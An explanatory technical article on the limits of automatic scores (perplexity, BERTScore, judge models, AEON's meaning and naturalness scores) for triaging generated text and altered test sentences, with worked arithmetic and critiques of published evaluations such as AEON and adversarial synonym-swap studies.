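# Limits of Combining Automated Quality Scores with Human Review of Generated Text

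## What the scores measure and where human review comes in

Developers use computer programs that generate text to translate and summarise documents, to make training data for classifiers (programs that sort texts into categories) and to write test sentences for other systems. Training and test texts usually carry a label, which is the answer that goes with the text, such as "negative" for an unfavourable film review. Some output is ungrammatical or awkward, loses a meaning it should have kept or carries the wrong label. The programs write far more than people can check in full, so developers score all of it automatically and have people read a part.

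*Evaluation of Text Generation* (Celikyilmaz, Clark and Gao, 2020) gives the usual reason for relying on automatic metrics in day-to-day work: human judgement is the gold standard for almost every kind of generated text, but it is expensive. Evaluation has since become more automated. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the evaluation methods of 3,334 conference papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025 and found that about 95% used automatic metrics. The share using judge models, which are language models that grade or label text in place of a person, rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025, while the share using human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%. Only 16% of the 2025 papers checked their judge model against people.

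The harm an inaccurate score does depends on how the developer uses it. If the developer discards every item below a cut-off, inaccurate scores lead them to throw away sound text and keep faulty text, and nobody sees either mistake. In triage, the developer uses the score to choose which items people read and in what order. Reviewers can overrule the score on any item that reaches the queue, but not on the items that never get there. A developer may also replace review with the score altogether, as many users of judge models now do, and then relies entirely on how well the score agreed with people when somebody last compared the two.

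### One deleted word

Take the sentence "I do not like the movie", with the label "negative". A program makes a variant by deleting a word at random, and the word happens to be "not". The result, "I do like the movie", is good English and reads naturally enough. Its meaning is the opposite of the original's, and the label "negative", which the program copied across, is now wrong. Grammaticality and fluency have survived the edit; meaning and label correctness have not. (Meaning and label can also come apart. Replace "movie" with "soundtrack" in the original and the meaning changes, but "negative" is still right.)

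Developers do make training text this way. *EDA* (2019) used random deletion alongside synonym replacement, random insertion and random swapping of words. Its researchers acknowledged that the original labels may no longer hold if a sentence changes too much, so they fed originals and variants to a trained neural network and plotted the network's internal representations. The variants were close to their originals, which the researchers took as a sign that most labels still held. This is weak evidence in this case, since a network that gives little weight to "not" would also place "I do like the movie" close to its original.

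*Data Augmentation for Neural NLP* (2023) defines the "safety" of an edit as the probability that it leaves the label correct. Safer edits do not necessarily lead to better classifiers. In results the survey cites, random deletion and swapping helped more than synonym replacement did. Developers therefore have reason to keep using edits that sometimes make labels incorrect, and to want a score that can identify those cases.

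### Scores for grammar and fluency

The oldest kind of grammaticality score comes from a rule-based checker, which compares a text with a set of error patterns. The *development overview* for LanguageTool, a widely used checker, includes a simple rule that searches for "half an our" and suggests "half an hour". Other rules match sequences of words or parts of speech. The sample code in LanguageTool's *java api* shows that the program returns a list of matches, each with its position, a message and suggested corrections. A developer can turn this list into a score by counting matches per sentence or per hundred words. A text with no matches gets a perfect score, even if it contains errors that no rule covers.

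An acceptability classifier learns from sentences labeled acceptable or unacceptable. *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments* (2018) introduced the standard English collection of such sentences, the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA). A developer trains a language model further on this collection, and the model then estimates the probability that a new sentence is acceptable.

Fluency scores usually come from a language model's own probabilities. The model goes through the text token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one) and gives each token a probability in view of the tokens before it. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability:

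$$\text{PPL}(X) = \exp\left\{-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right\}$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th token, $x_{<i}$ is all the tokens before it, $t$ is the number of tokens scored and $p_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns. If the model gave every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. Text with lower perplexity counts as more fluent.

Perplexity depends on the set-up as well as the text. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, a documentation page for a software library, states that the way the software splits text into tokens directly affects the score. The amount of context also matters. On one standard test text, GPT-2 had a perplexity of 19.44 when the code cut the text into separate blocks and 16.44 when the blocks overlapped. A cut-off that suits one set-up may therefore not suit another. The formula also does not fit masked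 models such as BERT, which predict a hidden word from the words on both sides, although AEON, a scorer for altered test sentences, uses a masked-word variant.

Perplexity is a poor stand-in for grammaticality. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) explain in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* that a sentence's probability depends on how likely anyone is to express that message, as well as on whether the sentence is grammatical. GPT-2 gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the correct "The moons emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons. When the researchers pooled grammatical and ungrammatical sentences from five English datasets, no version of the probability score reached an AUC above 0.75 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). On matched pairs of sentences that differ in little except the error, the same models gave the correct sentence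 the higher probability about 80% of the time. A batch of generated text is much more like the pool than the pairs, so a single perplexity cut-off for the whole batch is likely to perform about as poorly as the scores did on the pool.

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, trained a simple classifier on a model's internal states, using ordinary sentences and copies damaged by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. The classifier was better than probability at judging grammar but worse at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones, so a developer who switches to this purer grammar score loses some ability to catch nonsense. The training data also gives a rough idea of how often the "not" problem can arise. A language model classified 93.72% of the damaged copies from 5,000 sentence pairs as ungrammatical. About one in sixteen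 therefore stayed grammatical after a random edit, as "I do like the movie" does.

Some scores combine several ingredients. GRUEN, which Zhu and Bhat (2020), in *GRUEN for Evaluating Linguistic Quality of Generated Text*, designed for summaries, dialogue and similar output, is the sum of four parts:

- Grammaticality: for each sentence, BERT's log-probabilities for the words when each is hidden in turn, plus the output of a classifier trained on CoLA's 10,657 sentences, averaged over the text.
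- Non-redundancy: a deduction of 0.1 for each sign that two sentences repeat one another.
- Focus: a deduction of 0.1 when neighbouring sentences have almost nothing to do with each other.
- Structure and coherence: a penalty from a model trained to detect passages in swapped order.

The total GRUEN score lies between 0 and 1. On 2,086 machine-written news summaries, its correlation with people's ratings of overall linguistic quality was 0.54, compared with 0.19 for the best version of ROUGE, a word-overlap score. This is an improvement, but the ratings were about language. A single short sentence has no other sentences to repeat or contradict, so only the grammar part of GRUEN applies, and "I do like the movie" has no grammar problem.

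### Scores for similarity

A natural way to check for a changed meaning is to compare the new text with the original. Word-overlap scores such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words or short word sequences that two texts share. In the running example, this count ranks the wrong text higher. "I do like the movie" reverses the meaning, but all five of its words occur in the six-word original. The shares are therefore 5/5 and 5/6, and their harmonic mean, the usual way of combining them, is 0.91. "The film was not for me" keeps both the meaning and the label but scores 0.33, because it shares only "the" and "not" with the original.

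Embeddings were meant to fix the second of these numbers. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word or a text, such that items with related uses get similar lists. BERTScore, which Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, proposed, compares each token of one text with each token of the other by the similarity of their embeddings, so that "film" can count as a near match for "movie". Write $S_{ij}$ for the similarity between token $i$ of the reference text $r$ and token $j$ of the new text $h$. Each token keeps its best match, and the score combines the two averages:

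$$R=\frac{1}{|r|}\sum_{i}\max_{j}S_{ij},\qquad P=\frac{1}{|h|}\sum_{j}\max_{i}S_{ij},\qquad \text{BERTScore}=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

*Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) adds a cut-off to this calculation and accepts an answer if its score reaches the cut-off. The formula shows why negation is a problem. Every token of "I do like the movie" has an obvious match in the original. Only the original's "not" has a poor match, and averaging it with five good ones lowers the score only slightly.

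Embedding a whole sentence at once does not fix this. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) compared the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a negated version and with a paraphrase that people had rated 0.96 out of 1 for similarity. Eight of nine embedding models gave the negated version a higher similarity to the original (0.93 to 0.97) than they gave the paraphrase, and the ninth scored the two equally. On a larger set, the models did better with close paraphrases, scoring the true paraphrase above the negation in 77% of cases where people had rated the pair between 0.8 and 1. For pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8, they did so only about half the time. Cao's remedy gives more weight to the parts of the embedding that respond to negation. This improves results but has to be switched on for tasks where negation matters.

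Similarity scores can also be too high for text with no connection to its source. *What Are We Actually Decoding?* (2026) examines programs that reconstruct language from brain recordings. In that study, fixed outputs that did not use the recordings still received non-trivial BERTScores, even though nearly every word was wrong.

### Scores for the label

A label-alignment score measures how well a text matches its label. In the simplest version, the score is the probability that a classifier trained on texts with trustworthy labels gives to the text's intended label. If "I do like the movie" were labeled "negative", a competent sentiment classifier would give that label a low probability, and the text would go to the front of the review queue. A low score may mean that the label is wrong or only that the text is hard to classify. If the scoring classifier learned from the same kind of data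 as the system under test, the two are likely to make the same mistakes, so some wrong labels will get high scores.

The other version uses a judge model, which can grade any property that a prompt can describe. *Examining the Metrics for Document-Level Claim Extraction in Czech and Slovak* (2025) uses one on the expectation that embedding scores would treat "Jan goes to work" and "Jan does not go to work" as nearly the same. In *OPENLGAUGE* (Kartáč, Lango and Dušek, 2025), the prompt contains the task, the input, the output and a definition of the one aspect to grade. Five models each mark the passages with errors, explain the errors, rate their severity from 1 to 5 and choose an overall grade from "Unacceptable" to "Excellent"; the score is the average of the five grades. On two collections of summaries with human ratings of factual consistency, the average correlation with the human ratings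 was 0.68, against 0.30 for BERTScore and 0.17 for the simplest version of ROUGE. Judges are therefore well ahead of similarity scores at catching changed content, and the judges in this comparison were open models from 2024.

Language models used as judges are less reliable at scoring one property separately from others. Kartáč and colleagues put explicit rules in the prompt to keep the models on the aspect being scored, because language models are known to confuse aspects. In the human-checked part of the survey by Yang and colleagues, judges agreed moderately well with people on overall quality, but the median correlation for fluency and coherence was near or below 0.4. A judge's good record on overall quality is therefore weak evidence that it can judge any particular fault.

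### When the name and the criterion differ

Some of that disagreement may start with the people who design the ratings. Belz, Mille and Thomson (2025), in *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions*, report that papers very often evaluate something other than the criterion they name. They base this on a survey of 165 papers with human evaluations, in which more than 200 criterion names came down to 71 distinct criteria. Three of their examples use the name "Fluency". One paper had people judge "the question fluency" without defining it further. Another defined fluency as being grammatical and syntactically well-formed, which is grammaticality. The third required correct grammar and correct logic, which are two criteria other than fluency.

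The habit persists in prompts for judge models. Guidelines for a series of summarisation contests, which Zhu and Bhat reproduce, list "capitalization errors or obviously ungrammatical sentences" under Grammaticality. *SCALES* (2026) and *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) use the same phrase to define Fluency, although the latter's rubric also penalises awkward phrasing. Human raters in *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) were similarly told to consider English natural as long as it was grammatically correct.

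Belz and colleagues distinguish grammaticality from fluency. They define grammaticality by countable errors, so a text can be perfectly grammatical, whereas fluency is how well a text flows and can usually be improved. They class sentiment as content rather than form, so it belongs to neither. If a grammar score correlates strongly with "fluency" ratings, this may only mean that the raters were judging grammar too. Papers often don't state what a metric is supposed to measure. In a sample of 50 papers, two annotators working for Yang and colleagues found such a statement for only 21 to 36% of the mentions of a metric.

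### How to tell whether a score works

Precision is the share of flagged items that are faulty, and recall is the share of all faulty items that the score flags. Precision is easy to estimate because people can read the flagged items, but estimating recall requires knowing which faults the score missed. In the survey by Yang and colleagues, language models picked out papers on text generation, and people then read 110 of them. For identifying text-generation papers, precision was 0.78 and recall 0.98. But the models had selected all 110 papers, so this sample provides little information about the papers they rejected. The survey team's check of 120 randomly drawn rejects is more informative, and both readers agreed with the rejection of 117 of them.

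Unlike precision and recall, AUC needs no cut-off. It is the chance that the score ranks a random faulty item as worse than a random sound one, with ties counting as half. Average precision is calculated by going down the same ranking from the worst score, as a reviewer would, and averaging the precision reached at each faulty item. If the first and fourth of five texts in the queue are faulty, the precision is 1/1 at the first faulty text and 2/4 at the second, so the average precision is 0.75. The AUC is 0.67 because four of the six possible pairs of a faulty and a sound text are in the right order.

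If we replace each sound text with ten, the AUC is still 0.67, but the second fault moves down to position 22, the precision there is 2/22, and the average precision drops to 0.55. The drop reflects rarer faults rather than a worse score. Average precision is therefore hard to interpret without the fault rate. For a random ranking of a large batch, it is about equal to the share of faulty texts, so a value of 0.2 is poor if a fifth of the texts are faulty and quite good if one in a hundred is.

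When people give grades instead of verdicts, researchers mostly report the Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. GRUEN's correlation of 0.54 accounts for about 29% of the variation in the human ratings (0.54 squared). Because a correlation describes the whole range of scores, it can be fairly high even if the score performs badly around the cut-off used to make decisions.

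Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters, or between a person and a judge model, after allowing for luck:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate to expect by chance. If two reviewers each mark 10% of labels as wrong, entirely at random, they will agree on 82% of the texts. Agreement of 90% then gives a kappa of only 0.44. The allowance matters most where nearly everything gets the same verdict. In *The Imperfective Paradox in Large Language Models* (2026), people rated generated test sentences separately for grammar, fluency and clarity of meaning, which is good practice, and any two raters were within one point of each other 98% of the time. But the average rating was 4.5 out of 5. Raters who handed out fours and fives without reading would have agreed about as often.

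### Ten thousand texts and two thousand readings

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 generated texts, 1,000 have the wrong label. Reviewers have time to read 2,000, so they read those with the lowest scores. For simplicity, we assume they correct every wrong label they read.

If the score is unrelated to label errors, the queue is no better than a random draw. Reviewers correct about 200 errors, and about 800 remain among the 8,000 unread texts. The residual error rate, meaning the share of faulty items among those accepted without review, is still 10%. A pure grammar score could easily have this problem, because edits like deleting "not" can change the correct label while leaving the sentence grammatical.

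If half of the errors fall in the queue, 500 remain outside it, and the residual error rate is 500/8,000, or 6.25%. Precision in the queue is 25% and recall is 50%. Other cases follow by the same arithmetic:

| Wrong labels in the queue | Wrong labels left unread | Residual error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 900 | 11.25% |
| 200 | 800 | 10% |
| 500 | 500 | 6.25% |
| 800 | 200 | 2.5% |
| 920 | 80 | 1% |

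The result in the top row can also occur if the mislabelled texts read better than the rest, because a fluency score then ranks them last for review. To get the unread texts down to 1% wrong, a score would have to put 92% of the errors into the fifth of the batch that people read. The scores above fall far short of that for grammar, and even further short for labels.

Discarding the 2,000 lowest-scoring texts unread would leave the same 8,000 texts with the same error rate. In the 6.25% case, it would also discard 1,500 correctly labelled texts that reviewers would have kept. Using the score instead of review and discarding nothing would leave all 1,000 errors.

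In practice, nobody knows the values in the middle column of the table. A team that finds 500 wrong labels in its queue cannot tell from the queue alone whether the unread texts contain another 50 or another 500. It would need something like a random audit of those texts to find out.

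## Scoring altered test sentences for meaning and naturalness

Testers often check a text classifier by making small edits to labelled texts. They intend each edit to preserve the correct label, so they report an error if the classifier changes its answer. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. It spares testers from labelling new texts, but somebody still has to read the reported errors, because an edit may have changed the correct label. In that case, the classifier was right to change its answer, and the report is a false alarm.

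To reduce that reading, *AEON* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduces two automatic scores. One measures how similar the altered text is to the original, and the other measures how fluent the altered text is. In one of the paper's examples, the edit deletes "not" from "I do not like the movie." Neither score uses the label, so AEON can detect a wrong label only if the edit also shows up as a change in meaning.

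### The meaning score

Most of the edits AEON handles replace a single word. Comparing whole sentences works badly for these edits, partly because words with opposite meanings appear in similar sentences and so get similar embeddings. In BERT, "reject" and "accept" have a cosine similarity of 0.846, where 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction. "Tom" and "Jack" have a similarity of 0.978, although swapping one name for the other can easily change whether one statement follows from another.

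As with the deleted "not", the unchanged words then dilute what difference there is. If nineteen of twenty words match perfectly and the twentieth has changed from "accept" to "reject", the average similarity is 0.992. BERTScore can also hide an edit altogether. If a program inserts "not" into "I do like the movie, though I did not watch it at cinema", the new "not" closely matches the one already there.

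AEON therefore compares the neighbourhood of each edit as well as the whole text:

1. Split both texts into tokens and find where they differ, using the Levenshtein distance (the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other).
2. Get an embedding for every token from a pretrained language model. These embeddings depend on the surrounding words.
3. Around each edit, take a window of five tokens, with the edited token in the middle, and compute the cosine similarity between the original window and the altered one. At the start or end of a text the window has three tokens.
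4. Compute the cosine similarity of the two whole texts.
5. Combine the lowest window similarity, the average window similarity and the whole-text similarity.

With the weights that Huang and colleagues chose, the score is

$$\text{Sim}=0.1\,\min_k s_k+0.2\,\bar{s}+0.7\,s_{\text{text}}$$

where $s_k$ is the similarity of the $k$-th pair of windows, $\bar{s}$ is their average and $s_{\text{text}}$ is the similarity of the whole texts. The minimum is there so that several harmless edits cannot average away one harmful edit.

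The windows also help with ambiguous words. In a question about an iPhone, one program changed "after 100% charged" to "after 100% indicted". "Charged" and "indicted" are synonyms in legal contexts, but embeddings that take account of "iPhone" and "plugged" should distinguish them.

The whole text still has most of the weight. If there is only one edit, the lowest window similarity is also the average, so the window counts for 30% of the score and the whole text for 70%. In the main worked example in Huang and colleagues, a program changed "a powerful, naturally dramatic piece of low-budget filmmaking" to "a terrible, naturally dramatic piece", and AEON scored the pair 0.58, far below the cut-off of 0.87. The researchers credit the window comparison for the low score. But for the total to be 0.58, the whole-text similarity must have been 0.83 or lower (unless the window similarity was negative,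 which would be unusual). The whole-text comparison had therefore detected much of the change too, so we can learn little from the example about how much the window added.

The window size is also uncertain. The pseudocode uses two tokens on either side of the edit, but the chosen value in the passage on tuning is four. According to that passage, one token was too few because tokenisers split some words into pieces, and the dilution returned at five or more.

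### The naturalness score

For naturalness, AEON hides each token in turn, as GRUEN does, and records the probability that BERT gives to the token that was really there. Call this $p_i$ for the $i$-th of $N$ tokens. The score combines the lowest probability with the average:

$$\text{Nat}=0.6\,\min_i p_i+0.4\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i$$

Huang and colleagues present this as a form of perplexity. Perplexity multiplies the probabilities together, so one very unlikely word changes the score a lot. The pseudocode instead takes an ordinary average, in which one unlikely word among twenty has little effect, and then restores the sensitivity by giving 60% of the weight to the least likely word.

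Scoring a text by its lowest word probability as well as its average is a sensible way to find the one word a program has mangled, but it also penalises correct words that are hard to guess, such as surnames. If the lowest probability is close to zero, the average has to be at least 0.525 for the text to reach AEON's cut-off of 0.21. The sentence about "terrible" filmmaking scored 0.22 and just passed, correctly, since its English is fine.

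### What people found in the reported errors

Huang and colleagues tested five BERT classifiers, one for each of five datasets. The classifiers for MR (short film reviews) and Yelp (longer customer reviews) decide whether a review is positive or negative. Those for SNLI and MNLI decide whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The classifier for QQP decides whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing.

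Four existing programs altered 400 texts from each dataset. Three of them search for word substitutions that change the classifier's answer, taking candidates from neighbouring embeddings, BERT's guesses for a hidden word or a knowledge graph. The fourth, CheckList, makes simpler changes such as contractions and different names. The programs produced 8,000 altered texts, and the classifiers' answers led to 3,262 reported errors.

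The researchers drew 100 reported errors from each dataset and had three crowd workers read each one. The workers rated, from 1 to 5, how similar the two texts were in meaning and how natural the altered text was. They also did the classification task and rated its difficulty. If the label most workers chose differed from the copied label, the researchers counted the case as a false alarm.

By that test, 44% of the reported errors were false alarms. The altered text had changed in meaning in 71% of cases and was unnatural in 57%, and only 15% had neither fault. These figures also fix the overlap between the two faults:

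| | Natural | Unnatural |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning kept | 15% | 14% |
| Meaning changed | 28% | 43% |

In more than a quarter of the reported errors, the meaning had changed but the text read naturally, as in "I do like the movie."

Here too, a sentence's meaning can change without its label changing. Even if every false alarm had a changed meaning, false alarms would make up only 44/71, or 62%, of the cases with a changed meaning, so at least 27% of all cases changed in meaning but kept their label. Huang and colleagues report that share as 11%, which fits their totals only if it covers just some of these cases, perhaps those that also read naturally.

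Whether a change of meaning matters depends on the task. Changing "home" to "cinema" in "I watched the movie at home, it was nice" leaves the label "positive" in a sentiment dataset. In an inference dataset where the second statement is "I went out for the movie", the same edit changes the label from "contradiction" to "entailment".

The ratings may overstate the link between meaning and label. In 66 cases, the workers chose a label different from the copied one but rated the two texts as close in meaning. The researchers considered this a sign of carelessness, reasoning that a changed label implies a changed meaning, and had two experienced annotators rate these cases again. They describe no similar check for cases where the meaning had changed but the label had not, so the second rating could only bring the two measures closer together. It may well have corrected real mistakes, but it will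 also make a score for meaning look somewhat better at finding false alarms.

The paper also miscounts the real errors. It states that only 1,435 of the 8,000 texts exposed an error in a classifier, but 1,435 is the estimated number of false alarms, or 44% of the 3,262 reports. The other 56%, about 1,827, are real errors. Sampling error alone makes this estimate uncertain by around 140 either way. The estimate also assumes that the false-alarm rate in a sample drawn equally from each dataset holds for all 3,262 reports, whose mix of datasets may have been different.

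The 44% rate applies to reported errors, and the rate among all the altered texts may be lower. An accurate classifier changes its answer when an edit changes the correct label, so texts with wrong labels are especially likely to be reported as errors.

The study cost £300, or 60p per case for three readings. Reading all 3,262 reports this way would have cost about £2,000, so full review was affordable for a test run of this size. AEON is more useful when testers run many such tests or repeat them after every change to a system.

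### High correlations and modest detection

Huang and colleagues compared both scores with the workers' ratings. The meaning score had an average correlation of 0.92 with the ratings and an average AUC of 0.74. For naturalness the averages were 0.82 and 0.63. The results for each dataset are as follows:

| Dataset | Meaning: correlation | Meaning: AUC | Naturalness: correlation | Naturalness: AUC |
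|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Yelp | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| SNLI | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| MNLI | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.65 |
| QQP | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.68 |

The AUCs support a much weaker conclusion than the correlations, which suggest that AEON could nearly replace the workers. For naturalness, the AUC is 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

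It is hard to see how the correlations and AUCs could both describe single texts. On MNLI, the naturalness score has a correlation of 0.98 but an AUC of 0.65. If scores and ratings follow roughly bell-shaped distributions and the line between natural and unnatural falls near the middle, a correlation of 0.98 would give an AUC of about 0.99, while an AUC of 0.65 would correspond to a correlation of about 0.33. The rival scores have the same mismatch. For example, InferSent, an older embedding model, has a correlation of 0.96 with the meaning ratings on MR but an AUC of only 0.68.

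The most likely explanation is that the researchers computed the correlations on grouped data, for example by averaging the scores of all texts with similar ratings and then correlating the averages. Detection is difficult because individual texts vary, and averaging removes most of that variation. Under the same bell-curve assumptions, AUCs of 0.75 and 0.63 correspond to correlations of about 0.54 and 0.29 for single texts. Sorting 100 texts by rating into five groups of twenty and correlating the group averages would raise these to roughly 0.94 and 0.79, close to the published 0.92 and 0.82. This is an inference, since Huang and colleagues do not mention any grouping, but they published the raw ratings and the script that calculates the measures, so readers can check it.

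The AUC is the relevant figure for triage because a reviewer's queue consists of single texts. It may slightly understate the scores' accuracy, because three workers' ratings of meaning or naturalness are noisy, and no score can agree perfectly with noisy ratings. The workers were fairly consistent in choosing labels (a multi-rater kappa of 0.76), but the researchers report no agreement figure for the meaning and naturalness ratings they used to validate AEON.

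The average precision for changed meaning, 0.69, is harder to interpret, because a random ranking would get about 0.71 if 71% of the texts are faulty. AEON's AUCs make it very unlikely that its ranking was worse than random. The researchers probably used a different cutoff between changed and unchanged texts for this calculation, or treated the unchanged texts as the ones to find.

AEON beat its rivals on average. The best rival on AUC for meaning was SimCSE, an embedding model, at 0.69. On QQP, however, AEON scored 0.63, well below the 0.76 for a simple count of neurons in the tested classifier that the altered text strongly activated and the original did not. AEON faced weak competition on naturalness because all the published rivals were neuron counts of this kind, which were not designed to measure language quality. Huang and colleagues left out grammar checkers, saying that these give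 no quantitative result, although counting a checker's matches would have given one. They also left out ordinary perplexity, so the comparison cannot show whether AEON's emphasis on the least likely word was an improvement.

The researchers chose the weights in both formulas by grid search, trying many combinations and keeping the best. They describe no separate set of texts for this, and they argue that the weights generalise because the same values worked on all five datasets. That argument is circular if the search used those same datasets. Tuning probably gave AEON only a small advantage, since there were just three weights to set and 500 rated cases, but AEON's lead over some other methods is also small. On SNLI, its average precision was 0.66, compared with 0.65 for SBERT, another embedding model.

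### What the filter kept

Huang and colleagues next used the scores to discard reported errors. The cut-off for meaning was 0.87 for sentiment, 0.90 for inference and 0.91 for question pairs, and the cut-off for naturalness was 0.21 for all three. Filtering lowered the false-alarm rate from 44.0% to 26.2%. The average meaning rating rose from 2.63 to 3.36 and the average naturalness rating from 2.92 to 3.31, so both averages were still only a little above the middle of the scale.

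For a tester who reads the surviving reports, the filter cuts the reading needed to find one real error by roughly a quarter, from an average of 1.8 reports to about 1.4. The reduction may be smaller on new data. The researchers needed human ratings to choose cut-offs that balanced correct and incorrect detections, and the identical starting rate of 44.0% suggests that they measured the improvement on the same 500 cases.

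They do not report how many cases survived, and this decides what the filter costs. Of the 500 reported errors, about 280 were real and 220 were false alarms. With a false-alarm rate of 26.2% among the survivors, the possibilities include these:

| Cases kept | Real errors kept | Real errors discarded | False alarms kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 74 | 206 | 26 |
| 200 | 148 | 132 | 52 |
| 300 | 221 | 59 | 79 |

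At most about 345 cases can have passed the filter, because with many more, the discarded cases would need an average meaning rating below 1, the bottom of the scale. Even at 345, the filter would have discarded about 25 real errors. Losing 200 errors may not matter to a tester who wants a few dozen clear failures to study, but it would matter a good deal to someone measuring how often a classifier fails, or on which kinds of text, since the discarded errors are unlikely to be a random selection.

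AEON may be more useful for choosing training data, where nobody has to decide about any particular case. In an experiment on MR, the researchers added misclassified test cases to a sentiment classifier's training set, in amounts from 5% to 25%. At every amount, classifiers trained with the cases AEON ranked highest were more accurate and harder to fool with further edits than classifiers trained with randomly chosen cases. With random cases, accuracy and robustness soon fell as the amount grew.

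### Later work on test cases

Since 2022, testers have increasingly used language models to write the edits, which avoids much of the bad grammar, but false alarms have remained common. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, applied 36 kinds of edit to inputs for three large language models, using simple code for some edits and a language model for the more complex ones. Of about 560,000 tests, 18% reported an error. The researchers read 967 of these reports, spread evenly over models, tasks and kinds of edit, and judged 62% to be real errors. *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the software from the study, gives false-alarm rates between 0% and 70% depending on the edit and the task.

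The most common cause of false alarms was an edit that changed the text too much or too little. One program, meant to introduce a harmless misspelling, turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into "What is the apitpul of Chile?". The software also used a similarity score to compare the models' answers, which caused other false alarms. In question answering, 31% of the false alarms arose because the score did not treat "unknown" as equivalent to a differently worded reply with the same meaning.

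Rerunning failed tests does not filter out false alarms caused by bad edits. When Cho and colleagues reran the failed tests, 46% of these false alarms failed in all ten runs, compared with 21% of the real errors. They suggest ranking failures by the kind of edit and the size of the similarity score, so that people inspect the most credible ones first, but they did not test how well such a ranking would work.

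A score like AEON's also covers only part of what can go wrong. *SANE* (2026), on tests for judge models, separates three conditions for a valid test case: the recipe for the edit suits the property under test, the program carried out the edit, and the expected result applies to the edited text. The probability that a case is valid is the product of the probabilities of each condition, given that the earlier ones hold. If each is 90%, only 73% of cases are valid. A similarity score can help check the edited text, but it cannot show whether the recipe was right for the task. Cho and colleagues give the example of replacing "great" with "superb" in a film review. The replacement is a good synonym, but a system that grades sentiment on a scale may be correct to give the edited review a higher grade.

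Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, scored meaning by entailment instead of similarity. A second model estimates the probability that the altered text follows from the original, and that the original follows from the altered text. The meaning score is the lower of the two, so it penalises both added and missing content. They measured fluency by how much the edit raised the text's perplexity under GPT-2, so that unusual wording in the original would not count against the edit. A text passed if its meaning score was above 0.08 and its perplexity rose by no more than about 35%.

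They had crowd workers check a sample of altered texts, and the two scores did very differently:

| | Meaning score | Fluency score |
|---|---|---|
| Texts judged | 297 | 317 |
| Sound texts before filtering | 82.5% | 70.0% |
| Sound texts among those passed | 94.7% | 76.0% |
| Faulty texts caught | 42 of 52 | 29 of 95 |
| Sound texts wrongly rejected | 66 | 13 |

A text counts as "sound" in the first column if its label still held, and in the second if it was fluent. The published table appears to have swapped its headings for false positives and false negatives, since the printed 94.7% and 76.0% are correct only if the headings are reversed. The meaning score rejected most of the texts whose labels had changed, but more than half of the texts it rejected were sound. The fluency score accepted two-thirds of the texts that people found unnatural.

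The 94.7% is not directly comparable with AEON's results, because Huang and colleagues sampled only reported errors, where wrong labels are likely to be concentrated, whereas Chen and Besenk sampled altered texts in general. Obvious failures can also occur even when the pass rate for correct labels is high. One of their own examples changes "It provides a fresh perspective" to "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective". The change has a meaning score of 0.65, far above the cut-off, though few readers would still call the sentence favourable.

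Chen and Besenk chose their cut-offs from the same data they later filtered, and they acknowledge that this may have biased the results. A more practical problem is that the accuracy of the scores depended on the editing method. When a language model removed or softened an important word, 80.6% of the altered texts passed both cut-offs and people accepted 74.1%. When a program deleted the word, 37.5% passed and people accepted 19.3%. For trigger words inserted at random, the figures were 31.4% and 8.6%. Random insertion was therefore not far behind deletion in pass rate, although people accepted less than half as many of its texts.

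## Synonym swaps judged by grammar checkers and by readers

Huang and colleagues applied AEON's cut-offs to finished test cases from other programs. Most of those programs also use their own cut-offs while searching for synonym swaps that change the classifier's answer, skipping any swap whose similarity score is too low. Scoring similarity is harder during this search than in ordinary text, because the search tends to find swaps that reverse a review's verdict but still score high enough to pass.

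### What readers made of the swaps

Two years before AEON, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, had readers judge texts that passed such cut-offs. They tested two programs, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, on reviews from MR, Yelp and IMDB (film reviews much longer than MR's). For each program and dataset, they drew 100 altered texts that had changed a classifier's answer. Ten crowd workers saw each text beside its original and rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the changes "preserve the original meaning". The researchers proposed an average of 4 ("agree") as the minimum for a valid test case. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70.

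The wording of the question affects how people rate the texts. Earlier studies often asked how similar the two texts were, and people tend to call texts similar if they share most of their words, so human raters had the same weakness as a word-overlap score. In one review, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", which left ten of the sentence's thirteen words untouched. Even with the clearer question, on average only about five of the ten workers chose the most common answer, so one person's rating of one text is weak evidence.

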